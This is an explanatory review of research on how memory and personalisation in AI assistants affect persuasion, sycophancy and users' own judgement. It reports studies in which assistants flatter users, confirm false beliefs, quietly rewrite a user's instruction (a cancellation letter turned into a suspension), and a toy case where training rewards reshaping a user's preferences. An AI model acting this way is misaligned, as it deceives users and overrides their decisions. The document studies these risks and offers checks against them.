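Both versions of the figure compare GPT-4 with the six facts to a human without them, so neither measures how much personalisation adds. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing the odds ratio with the facts (1.812) by the ratio without them (1.219) gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. Equivalently, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time.

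The original paper reported that last comparison as significant, with a P value of 0.04, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the six facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

A much larger experiment gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and tried three kinds of personalisation:

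- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with these opinions and nine further facts about each person, such as age and party.
- They used a second model, which had all this information, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method in any of the studies added more than 1 point. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so the gain from personalisation was about a twentieth of that. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points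 apart, eight times the gain from personalisation.

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4 and their interval is wide enough to include a very small gain.

One likely reason for the small gain is that people explain their views as they argue, so a model without stored data soon gets much of the same information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Much of this difference may come from the model answering the objections people raise. The simplest kind of personalisation gave the model each participant's opinion and reasons in advance, but many participants would probably have typed these in their first message or two anyway.

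Smaller experiments also suggest that giving a model someone's profile doesn't guarantee more influence. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a personalised debater did worse than static written arguments, while one that combined personalisation with made-up statistics consistently did better. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read political texts and gave every model the reader's profile. GPT-4's texts changed people's views no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments did increase its effect, but no group read texts written without the profiles, so the experiment can't show what the profiles added.

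Pooling the existing studies would not yet settle how much personalisation adds to influence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and humans, but only one, from Salvi and colleagues' debates, involved personalisation.

### When the data are wrong

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two of the few experiments that include messages personalised with false data about the reader. They showed Americans six short social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with the opposite traits. For example, an older,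 religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, the right profile brought in no significantly larger donations than a generic post, and the wrong profile reduced them. The second, with 642 people, gave these results:

| Post | Average share of the bonus, all posts | Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts, out of 7 |
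|---|---|---|
| Fits the reader | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Fits the opposite sort of person | 11.0% | 4.55 |

This time personalisation did increase donations, by about a quarter of a cent per post. GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before, so the different result may have come from the new human writers, who were addressing people like themselves, from the new sample of readers, or from chance.

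In the ratings, by contrast, readers found GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, but they marked the mismatched posts down by about 0.4 points. An assistant with false information about its user may therefore be less persuasive than one with no information. However, Caffier and colleagues' false profiles were wrong about nearly everything. A saved note that the former gambler enjoys football betting, based on a question asked for a brother, is a much smaller error and might not put the user off in the same way.

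### An assistant that mentions the user's background

Yazan and colleagues tested personalisation closer to what ChatGPT does when it explains a subject in terms of the user's job. They asked 407 people in Britain about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again.

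The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4, used the same arguments with everyone. Half the participants got explanations with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. Separately, half got a warm tone, with praise and emojis. The researchers measured how far each person's confidence in the experts fell, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Referring to the user's background made it about 7 points less persuasive, and so did warmth. An assistant with both was only about 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made the replies about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. The assistant also announced each time that it would explain things based on the person's background, which may have sounded like a sales technique.

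The assistant's style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The city was fictional and nobody had anything to lose, but the assistant persuaded these people to abandon the experts' advice on a subject they knew nothing about, without needing any information about them.

### Five days of personal advice

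People talk to a personal assistant for much longer than ten minutes, and often about their own lives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to these conditions. For 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships, on subjects such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation.

One group's model started afresh every day. In another group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, much like an assistant with memory. For a third group, the researchers turned answers to a long questionnaire about personality, hobbies and life events into a profile that the model received each day. Participants in both personalised groups noticed that the model was adapting to them.

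Most of the changes over the week happened in all three groups. People felt closer to the model each day and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it remembered them. After five days, the groups did not differ detectably in closeness, regret about what they had shared, or how many of the model's impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

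Personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice. After the first session, they were about 0.35 standard deviations less receptive to the model with memory, and 0.41 less receptive to the one with a profile, than to the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may feel intrusive when it seems to know something about someone it has just met. That could be true of the model with the profile, but the model with memory had nothing to remember on the first day and, according to a footnote in the paper, differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions on how to personalise. The instructions alone can change how people respond, so a group whose model was given a stranger's data would have been useful here too.

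Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The researchers counted personal disclosures in the messages and found an average of 3.34 with the memory model and 3.04 with the ordinary one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The count also grew faster with memory, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16. People in the memory group did not report more intimate conversations than the others, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more. They also accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions in the over-reliance test. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons of this kind they made, so some of these results may be due to chance. If the disclosure result holds up, memory gives the model more to remember, because it can save each extra disclosure as another note.

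After five days of advice from the ordinary model or the one with memory, people were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose model had a profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues think a model that draws on a questionnaire may seem more like a machine than one that continues yesterday's conversation, and so less like a replacement for a friend. They didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to treat all kinds of personalisation as the same.

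The model in this study was trying to help, so the results say little about a company that wants its assistant to sell loans.

### Adapting to a heartbeat

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest study and found the largest effect. In it, 24 people argued with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations. In two of them, the chatbot received these measurements and had instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. The participants learned about this only halfway through.

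Before participants were told about the measurements, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). Once they were told, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot had become less able to shift their views. One participant knew about the measurements but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

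These results don't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. It asked fewer questions and made more statements when it had the measurements, and that alone might have made it more convincing. The chatbot also always received the data and the instructions together, so their effects can't be separated. Giving it another person's heartbeat data would have shown whether the participant's own data mattered. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

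In a preliminary test in the same study, Wei and colleagues gave the model the measurements, the instructions, both or neither, and asked judges whether its replies seemed to adapt to the person's emotions. The judges said yes 99.6% of the time when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The model made almost no visible use of the measurements unless it was instructed to. This result may not carry over to ordinary memory, because a model can use a saved note such as "User has stopped gambling" far more easily than a figure for pupil size. Still, it suggests that a provider's instructions matter as much as the number of saved notes.

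### What could explain the differences

Some of these models had more useful personal information to work with than others. Age and party affiliation are a crude guide to what would persuade somebody. Teeny and Matz, as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, expect tailoring to work only when it draws on something that matters to the person, such as moral values. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and her co-workers in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than generic ones.

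Matching an assistant's personality to the user's does not reliably make it more persuasive either. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk for a few minutes to an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5, which argued for or against a position such as higher taxes on the rich. The model was no better at changing opinions when its personality matched the user's, and introverts trusted the introverted version less than extroverts did.

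The effect of personalisation also depends on whether the data change the model's arguments or only how it presents them. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed in their experiment. They cite other research in which explanations built around people's own criteria for a decision increased agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks, while imitating people's way of speaking made them rely on it less. This distinction may explain why political experiments find so little effect from personalisation. The reasons for and against school uniforms are much the same for everyone, whereas the reasons for taking out a loan vary from person to person. An assistant that remembers a daughter's school trip can point out that the loan would pay for it, which a generic sales pitch could not do.

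Whether agreeing with users appears to make a model more influential also depends on whether a study measures trust or opinion change. Participants in Eder and colleagues' study trusted the model more, and found it more persuasive, when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed more when it disagreed with them. Part of that change may not be real, since people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between.

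None of these experiments gave a persuasive assistant months of a person's own notes and then measured a real decision in that person's life. The political experiments tested persuasion without that history, and *Tailored to you* used five days of history but did not involve persuasion. None of them tested the two together, which is the combination that matters for the former gambler.

### What a user may infer from "it knows a lot about me"

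On current evidence, an assistant with an empty memory can persuade people nearly as well as one with a long list of notes about its user, so it deserves nearly as much caution. Deleting the notes is worthwhile for privacy, but it offers little protection against an assistant whose provider has told it to sell something.

The notes could still be harmful, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people, as it can with targeted ads. The average gain would also be 0.43 points if one person in a hundred moved 43 points and the rest didn't move, and that one person might be someone with a history of addiction.

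The experiments also leave out the most obvious use of personal data, choosing whom to approach, when, and with what. Researchers assign the topic and timing so that the groups are comparable. A bookmaker gains a great deal from knowing who used to gamble and that they find Saturdays hard, even if it sends everyone the same message. An assistant can likewise gain by offering different products to different people, as some models did when they recommended more expensive flights to wealthy profiles.

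Users can check for this kind of difference by adapting the repeated-question test for the influence of ads. The former gambler could ask how to make £140 last until the 28th, ten times with memory on and ten times in temporary chats that don't load the notes. Another ten temporary chats could start with a short description of somebody else. The user would then compare what the assistant recommends, since a friendlier tone means little by itself. If a loan comes up mainly when the saved notes are loaded, the user can delete them one at a time and repeat the question to find which one prompts the suggestion.

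## Checking the effect on the user's own judgement over time

An assistant with no hidden goal can still leave its users worse at running their own lives. It may take over their decisions, agree with them too readily, or keep treating them as the people they used to be. Tests for manipulation could miss all of these problems because nobody is trying to steer the user, and a single conversation may look harmless because the effects build up over months.

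| What goes wrong | In the example | The sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant takes over the deciding | The user asks each week how to spend Saturday and does whatever the reply suggests | The user's only reason for a choice is that the assistant suggested it |
| The assistant agrees too readily | The user says one small bet would be harmless, and the assistant praises this as a balanced attitude | The verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever way they put the question |
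| The assistant holds on to an old picture | In October the assistant argues against buying a £45 football ticket because of a note from March | Replies and drafts depart from what the user asked for |

### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which runs Claude. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

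A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The larger model also checked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

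| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude who is right or wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
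| Actions | The user regularly asks what to do about important matters | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but moderate ones are fairly common in some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure for software development, which made up around 40% of all use, was below 1%. When moderate cases are included, handing over actions seems to be the most common problem. Sharma and colleagues summarised 13,172 such conversations, compared with 7,883 for value judgements and 7,200 for beliefs.

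These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, many mild cases could still have been rated moderate. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so the figures might miss someone who asks Claude what to do in forty unremarkable chats, or someone who regretted its advice but didn't return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. People can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed, so a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the assistant is misleading them.

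Such conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Whether handing over decisions weakens judgement

The technology writer Nicholas Carr argues that people who outsource their thinking get worse at it. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, contrasts this with a more hopeful argument from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by extending what people can do without thinking. Mental effort is limited, so an assistant that handles trivial matters should leave more for important ones.

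Carr objects that people may lose the ability to think about important matters if they don't practise it. He relies on the "generation effect", the finding that people remember and understand things better when they have to work them out themselves. In one experiment, people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Those whose software showed them the permitted moves were quicker at first, but those without this help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

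Danaher accepts that people probably lose skills they stop using, but argues that the loss matters only if the skill does. His example is budgeting, which he found dull and did badly. When his bank began sorting his spending automatically, he stopped keeping track of it in his head and saved more money. He also cites research suggesting that being short of money uses up attention and self-control. If so, an assistant that takes over some of the work could leave people better able to deal with their problems. He would avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread widely, and the practical benefits are slight.

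This is a good reply to a general objection to assistants, but whether it applies to budgeting depends on the person. Danaher lost only a chore, whereas checking the balance every few days may help the former gambler stay in control. An assistant that keeps the accounts in order without involving them takes away a chance to notice a bad week. They could let it sort the payments and still work out for themselves what they can afford on Saturday.

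Losing a skill also matters more when the user has to supervise the assistant. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI systems seldom warn users before they fail, so users have to rely on their own sense that something looks wrong. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work without AI. In another, students with an AI tool gave each other better feedback, but did significantly worse once researchers took the tool away. That experiment didn't follow the students for long, so it shows that they depended on the tool, but not that they had lost a skill. Buijsman and colleagues agree with Danaher that some losses are harmless, such as a programmer losing the ability to write code unaided, but they worry more about people losing the ability to make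 decisions and form values.

A user can hand over a decision without noticing, because advice can have an effect without being convincing. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers asked 1,269 people whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. Each person first read advice for or against the sacrifice, either with or without an argument. The advice influenced their judgements even when it gave no reasons. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) suggest that assistants may increasingly anticipate what people want and act before being asked. An assistant that proposes a plan for Saturday every Thursday may save the user some trouble, but it also gives them one less chance to work out what they would like to do.

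### Memory and agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. In Sharma and colleagues' study, it was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare. Typically, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it.

Sycophantic replies can affect how people treat each other. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with someone and read an AI's reply. Compared with people who read a less flattering reply, those whose reply took their side rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less likely to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI slightly more and were more willing to use it again. If the former gambler asks about an argument with their husband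 over money, a sycophantic reply could make the next argument worse and still leave them pleased with the assistant.

Several experiments suggest that memory makes models more sycophantic, though by very different amounts. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and checked whether the replies found any fault with the writer. When the models also received a memory profile of one of the students, uncritical replies rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to any of the students, so a model can become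 more agreeable without knowing anything about its user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested what happens when a memory system stores a user's mistakes. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible but mistaken view, asked a model a question on the same subject, and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one. GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions when it was given the whole conversation, and on 41.2% when it was given only the notes made by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On questions about science and medicine, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

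The likely cause is that memory systems tend to save what the user claimed and leave out the assistant's correction. For example, the notes could include "User thinks small bets are harmless" but not the three paragraphs in which the assistant disagreed. When the simulated users admitted their mistake during the conversation, the rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. With accurate notes, the models also corrected many answers they had first got wrong, so memory shifts a model's answers towards whatever the notes contain.

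The conversations were artificial, and a model may have taken a note about someone's moral views as a request to respect them, which would help explain the large effect on moral questions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement, and counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points. The effect was probably smaller because these profiles mostly described the person, while Bensal and colleagues' notes contained the mistaken belief itself.

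Warm replies are not necessarily sycophantic. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made seven of nine models more emotionally validating about personal conflicts, but did not consistently make them accept the user's account of the problem. In open-ended personal advice, personalised replies accepted it less often. An assistant can say "That sounds like a hard week" and still advise against a bet, so users should look at what it recommends.

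### Why satisfaction can reward changing the user

Suppose a provider trains the budgeting assistant to maximise its user's satisfaction, which the provider measures each month from 0 to 1. The user wants frank warnings about overspending and finds them useful but unpleasant, so an assistant that gives such warnings scores 0.6 a month.

The assistant could instead spend the first month soothing the user's worries about money. That month scores 0.5 because the user still wants warnings. After that, the user is happy with easy reassurance, and every month scores 0.9.

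Over a single month, serving the user's present taste wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Over ten months, the totals are:

- Serving the present taste: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
- Changing the taste first: 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6

Changing the user is already ahead after two months, by 1.4 to 1.2. The attempt doesn't have to work reliably to have the higher expected total over ten months. If it succeeds with probability *p*, and the assistant goes back to giving warnings when it fails, that total is 0.5 + 9 × (0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)), or 5.9 + 2.7*p*. This exceeds the 6.0 from giving warnings throughout whenever *p* is above about 4%.

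*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her fast food, which would have horrified her when she gave the instruction. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

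The calculation assumes that the provider rewards the total over many months, scores each month by the user's taste at the time, and does not penalise changing that taste. It also assumes that the change lasts. Much of the feedback providers train on covers only single replies or conversations, which gives an assistant less reason to cultivate a taste that would earn it more reward later. Such feedback can still reward flattery that pleases people immediately.

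Even that pressure may be weaker than critics assume. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between AI replies. People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most often the two were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that deserved agreement. When users made invalid moral claims, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in one dataset and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in another. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. Selecting replies by its scores made little difference to the share that were disempowering. The toy case therefore shows what a certain kind of training would favour, but none of this is evidence that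 any provider's assistant has learned to do it.

A provider could remove the reward for changing the user by scoring every month by the taste the user had at the start. But if that taste really did change, the assistant would keep serving the old one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the assistant so cautious that it was often of little use. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a related trade-off. An assistant that follows people's exact preferences may miss how those preferences drift or keep people in poor routines, while one that follows an idealised version of those preferences may become hard to understand.

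### When an old picture overrides a new instruction

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override a current instruction without the user's permission. Such an assistant relies too much on who the user used to be, unlike a sycophantic one, which gives too much weight to what the user says now.

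Yang had six models each spend ten rounds discussing a business decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then reversed direction and asked for a message to put the new decision into effect. The models wrote one in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four, and in the rest it usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 messages, so they did not generally refuse the task.

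The messages the model delivered didn't always follow the instruction. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't asked for, such as an apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses announced that decision. In 36 others, the model wrote an email describing the plan to go public as merely paused or delayed.

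Yang then studied how people respond to such a substitution. 360 people invested an imaginary $10,000 in a startup and used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, with no indication of the difference.

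When the assistant did as people asked, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation letter. Of the 60 who received the altered letter, 45 (75%) sent it, which requested a suspension, and only seven sent a real cancellation. They were no more likely than the others to think the assistant had tried to change their minds, so users can't count on feeling that something is wrong.

It is less clear how many of the 45 acted against their wishes. Afterwards, 11 said they still wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. The letter may have changed the minds of those 34, or they may have been wavering already, since 43% of the people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. Participants couldn't edit the letter themselves and had no real money at stake. The study also tested a long conversation, not months of saved notes.

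Other groups had an assistant that openly questioned the decision or asked permission to give its view. In these groups, between 47% and 61% of people sent a letter, but every letter was a true cancellation. The drawback of open disagreement is that it stops some people from doing what they had decided to do, but at least they know they haven't done it.

Holding a user to an earlier decision is not lock-in if the user asked for it. In one of the public reports that Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant never to write complete code, in order to learn the project's structure. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The former gambler's day-long wait is also a standing rule that the user set. But if the assistant delays a £30 birthday present because it has inferred that "User has poor impulse control", it is applying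 a rule that the user never made.

### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also strengthen its user's judgement. In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic" assistant that would question people about their moral views and leave the conclusions to them. It would ask for reasons, check facts, and point out unclear ideas and gaps in logic. If the former gambler asked whether a £10 bet would be so bad, the assistant might ask what had changed since March and what they would do if they lost.

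This suits the accounts of autonomy based on reflection, because it gives people practice at reflecting. It also fits Sharma and colleagues' description of a conversation with no potential to distort values, in which the assistant helps users clarify what they value and offers several perspectives.

There is little direct evidence that Socratic assistants work. Yang cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which prompting people to examine an AI's advice made them less likely to over-rely on it, but that is quite different from months of Socratic conversation. Yang's own results are a reason for caution. In one group, the assistant reopened the decision without mentioning anything specific from the past, and only 55% of participants sent the letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant obeyed. Questions can therefore deter people from acting even when they don't contain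 an argument. They can also be manipulative, like the earlier example, "do you really want to do this to them again?". A Socratic assistant would suit a user who is still making up their mind better than one who has decided and wants the assistant to act.

### Checks that a user can run

To check whether the assistant is now making their decisions, the user can decide before asking it. On Thursday the former gambler writes down a plan for Saturday, the main reason for it and how sure they are, then asks the assistant and notes what they finally do. Changing the plan is fine if the reply contained a fact or a reason that they can repeat in their own words. If, after a month or so, they have often changed the plan without being able to say why, or have had trouble writing one at all, they have reason to worry. They could also do one month's budget alone and see whether it has become harder.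 Asking a friend for advice now and then is worthwhile too, since people in Google DeepMind's five-day study became less comfortable seeking advice from others.

The earlier test, asking the same question with memory on and off, also helps to show whether the assistant agrees because of what it has stored. Suppose it approves of a small bet in eight of ten chats with memory and three of ten without. If memory made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is a reason to check the stored notes but doesn't prove that they caused the agreement.

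This test misses an assistant that agrees with everyone, whether or not it has notes. The user can check for this by describing the argument about money in a temporary chat as though they were the husband. If the assistant takes the husband's side as readily as it took the user's, its support is little evidence that the user was right.

The saved notes need regular review, because one that was accurate in March may be wrong by October. The user can delete or rewrite any that no longer fit. If they have changed their mind, it is worth telling the assistant explicitly, since Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems readily picked up such retractions. Before sending anything the assistant has drafted, they should compare it with what they asked for, especially if the request goes against an earlier decision.

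They can also test whether the assistant makes things up about them. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions that check whether a model will confirm false memories. The former gambler could ask, "Didn't I tell you in June that small bets were fine?" when they never said so. If the assistant agrees, they should rely on the notes themselves rather than the assistant's account of their past.

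## Choosing limits for one's own assistant

Different results from the checks on an assistant call for different limits. If a loan comes up mainly when the assistant's saved notes are loaded, the user can restrict what it keeps. If the assistant appeals to guilt, the user can restrict how it argues. The user can lift a soft limit at once, but lifting a hard limit requires a delay, a penalty or another person's agreement.

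| What it restricts | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data kept | "Don't save anything about my husband" | The software deletes chats about money after 30 days, and changing this takes a week |
| Topics raised | "Never bring up betting" | The software filters betting out of sports news until a friend agrees to switch the filter off |
| Actions taken | The assistant asks "Are you sure?" before each payment | Payments above £50 go out after a day |
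| Ways of influencing | "Give me figures and don't appeal to guilt" | The user switches off praise and reminders for three months and can't switch them back on sooner |
| Outside persuaders let through | The assistant leaves bookmakers' offers out of its summary of the user's mailbox | The same filter, with two days' notice to remove it |

Most limits can stay soft. Few people will feel a sudden urge to let the assistant save notes about their husband, so making that limit hard to lift would only be a nuisance. The threat to that limit comes from the provider, and a delay that binds the user doesn't restrain the provider. A hard limit is worth the inconvenience when users expect that they will later want to lift it and then regret doing so. The former gambler needs hard limits mainly on payments and bookmakers' offers.

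### Self-binding from Ulysses to Elster

The classic story of self-binding is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him until the ship was past. The wax kept the crew from being tempted, and they would have drowned with him if they had obeyed. An assistant could likewise hold users to limits they set earlier, but its provider may have less to lose than the crew did if the assistant gives in.

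In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz explained why someone might need such a plan even without a temptation like the Sirens. A person who gives extra weight to the present will make a plan and then abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz's two remedies were to bind oneself in advance or to settle for a plan one will actually follow.

Thomas Schelling came to the subject from bargaining, where negotiators can gain by visibly giving up some of their options. In the 1970s he began to apply this idea to people who struggle with a habit, treating them as two selves who try to outmanoeuvre each other. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) turned the Ulysses story into a general account of rationality, in which people who know they will sometimes be irrational can sensibly prepare for it.

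The main difficulty with a self-imposed limit is that the user can lift it at any time. As Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". A hard limit therefore needs something outside the user's control at the moment they want to lift it, such as a clock, a deposit or a friend.

### Why a day's wait can be enough

Economists call the extra weight that people give to the present "present bias". Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, uses a simple formula for it. Leaving out the slight discount that people also apply to each further day, it is:

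value of a plan = what happens today + β × (everything that happens later)

Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias. With a β of 0.5, everything after today counts half.

Suppose a bet gives the user pleasure worth 10 today and costs 15 tomorrow, in lost money and regret.

- On Saturday, when the user can bet immediately, the bet is worth 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so they bet.
- On Friday, when the user thinks about betting on Saturday, it is worth 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5, so they hope that they won't.

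The user learns nothing new between Friday and Saturday. The only change is that the pleasure is now immediate and counts in full, while the downside is still in the future and counts half.

With a day's wait, a bet ordered on Saturday takes place on Sunday and is paid for on Monday. Both the pleasure and the cost are now in the future when the user decides, so the bet is again worth −2.5 and the user doesn't order it. The wait works even though it doesn't make the user any less biased.

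The wait also works however strong the bias is. Without it, this user bets whenever β is below two thirds. With the wait, the bet is worth β × (10 − 15), which is negative for any β above zero.

A permanent lock would also stop the bet, but it would block payments that the user has good reason to make. For example, a train ticket to visit a sister might be worth 20 and cost 15 the next day. With a day's wait, ordering it is worth 0.5 × (20 − 15) = 2.5, so the user still orders it. The wait causes trouble only when something loses much of its value overnight. If the sister is in hospital and the ticket will be worth only 12 tomorrow, the user will not pay 15 for it, so the limit needs an emergency exception.

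The calculation assumes that the user judges the bet correctly from a distance. Someone who wrongly expects it to bring 20 will order it as readily as the train ticket, and many gamblers overrate their chances. *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, a 2020 discussion paper, found that present bias could not be the only reason people depart from their plans, and that its results were consistent with excessive optimism. The experiment concerned demands on people's time, but the same caution applies here. The wait would also not help someone whose craving lasts all week.

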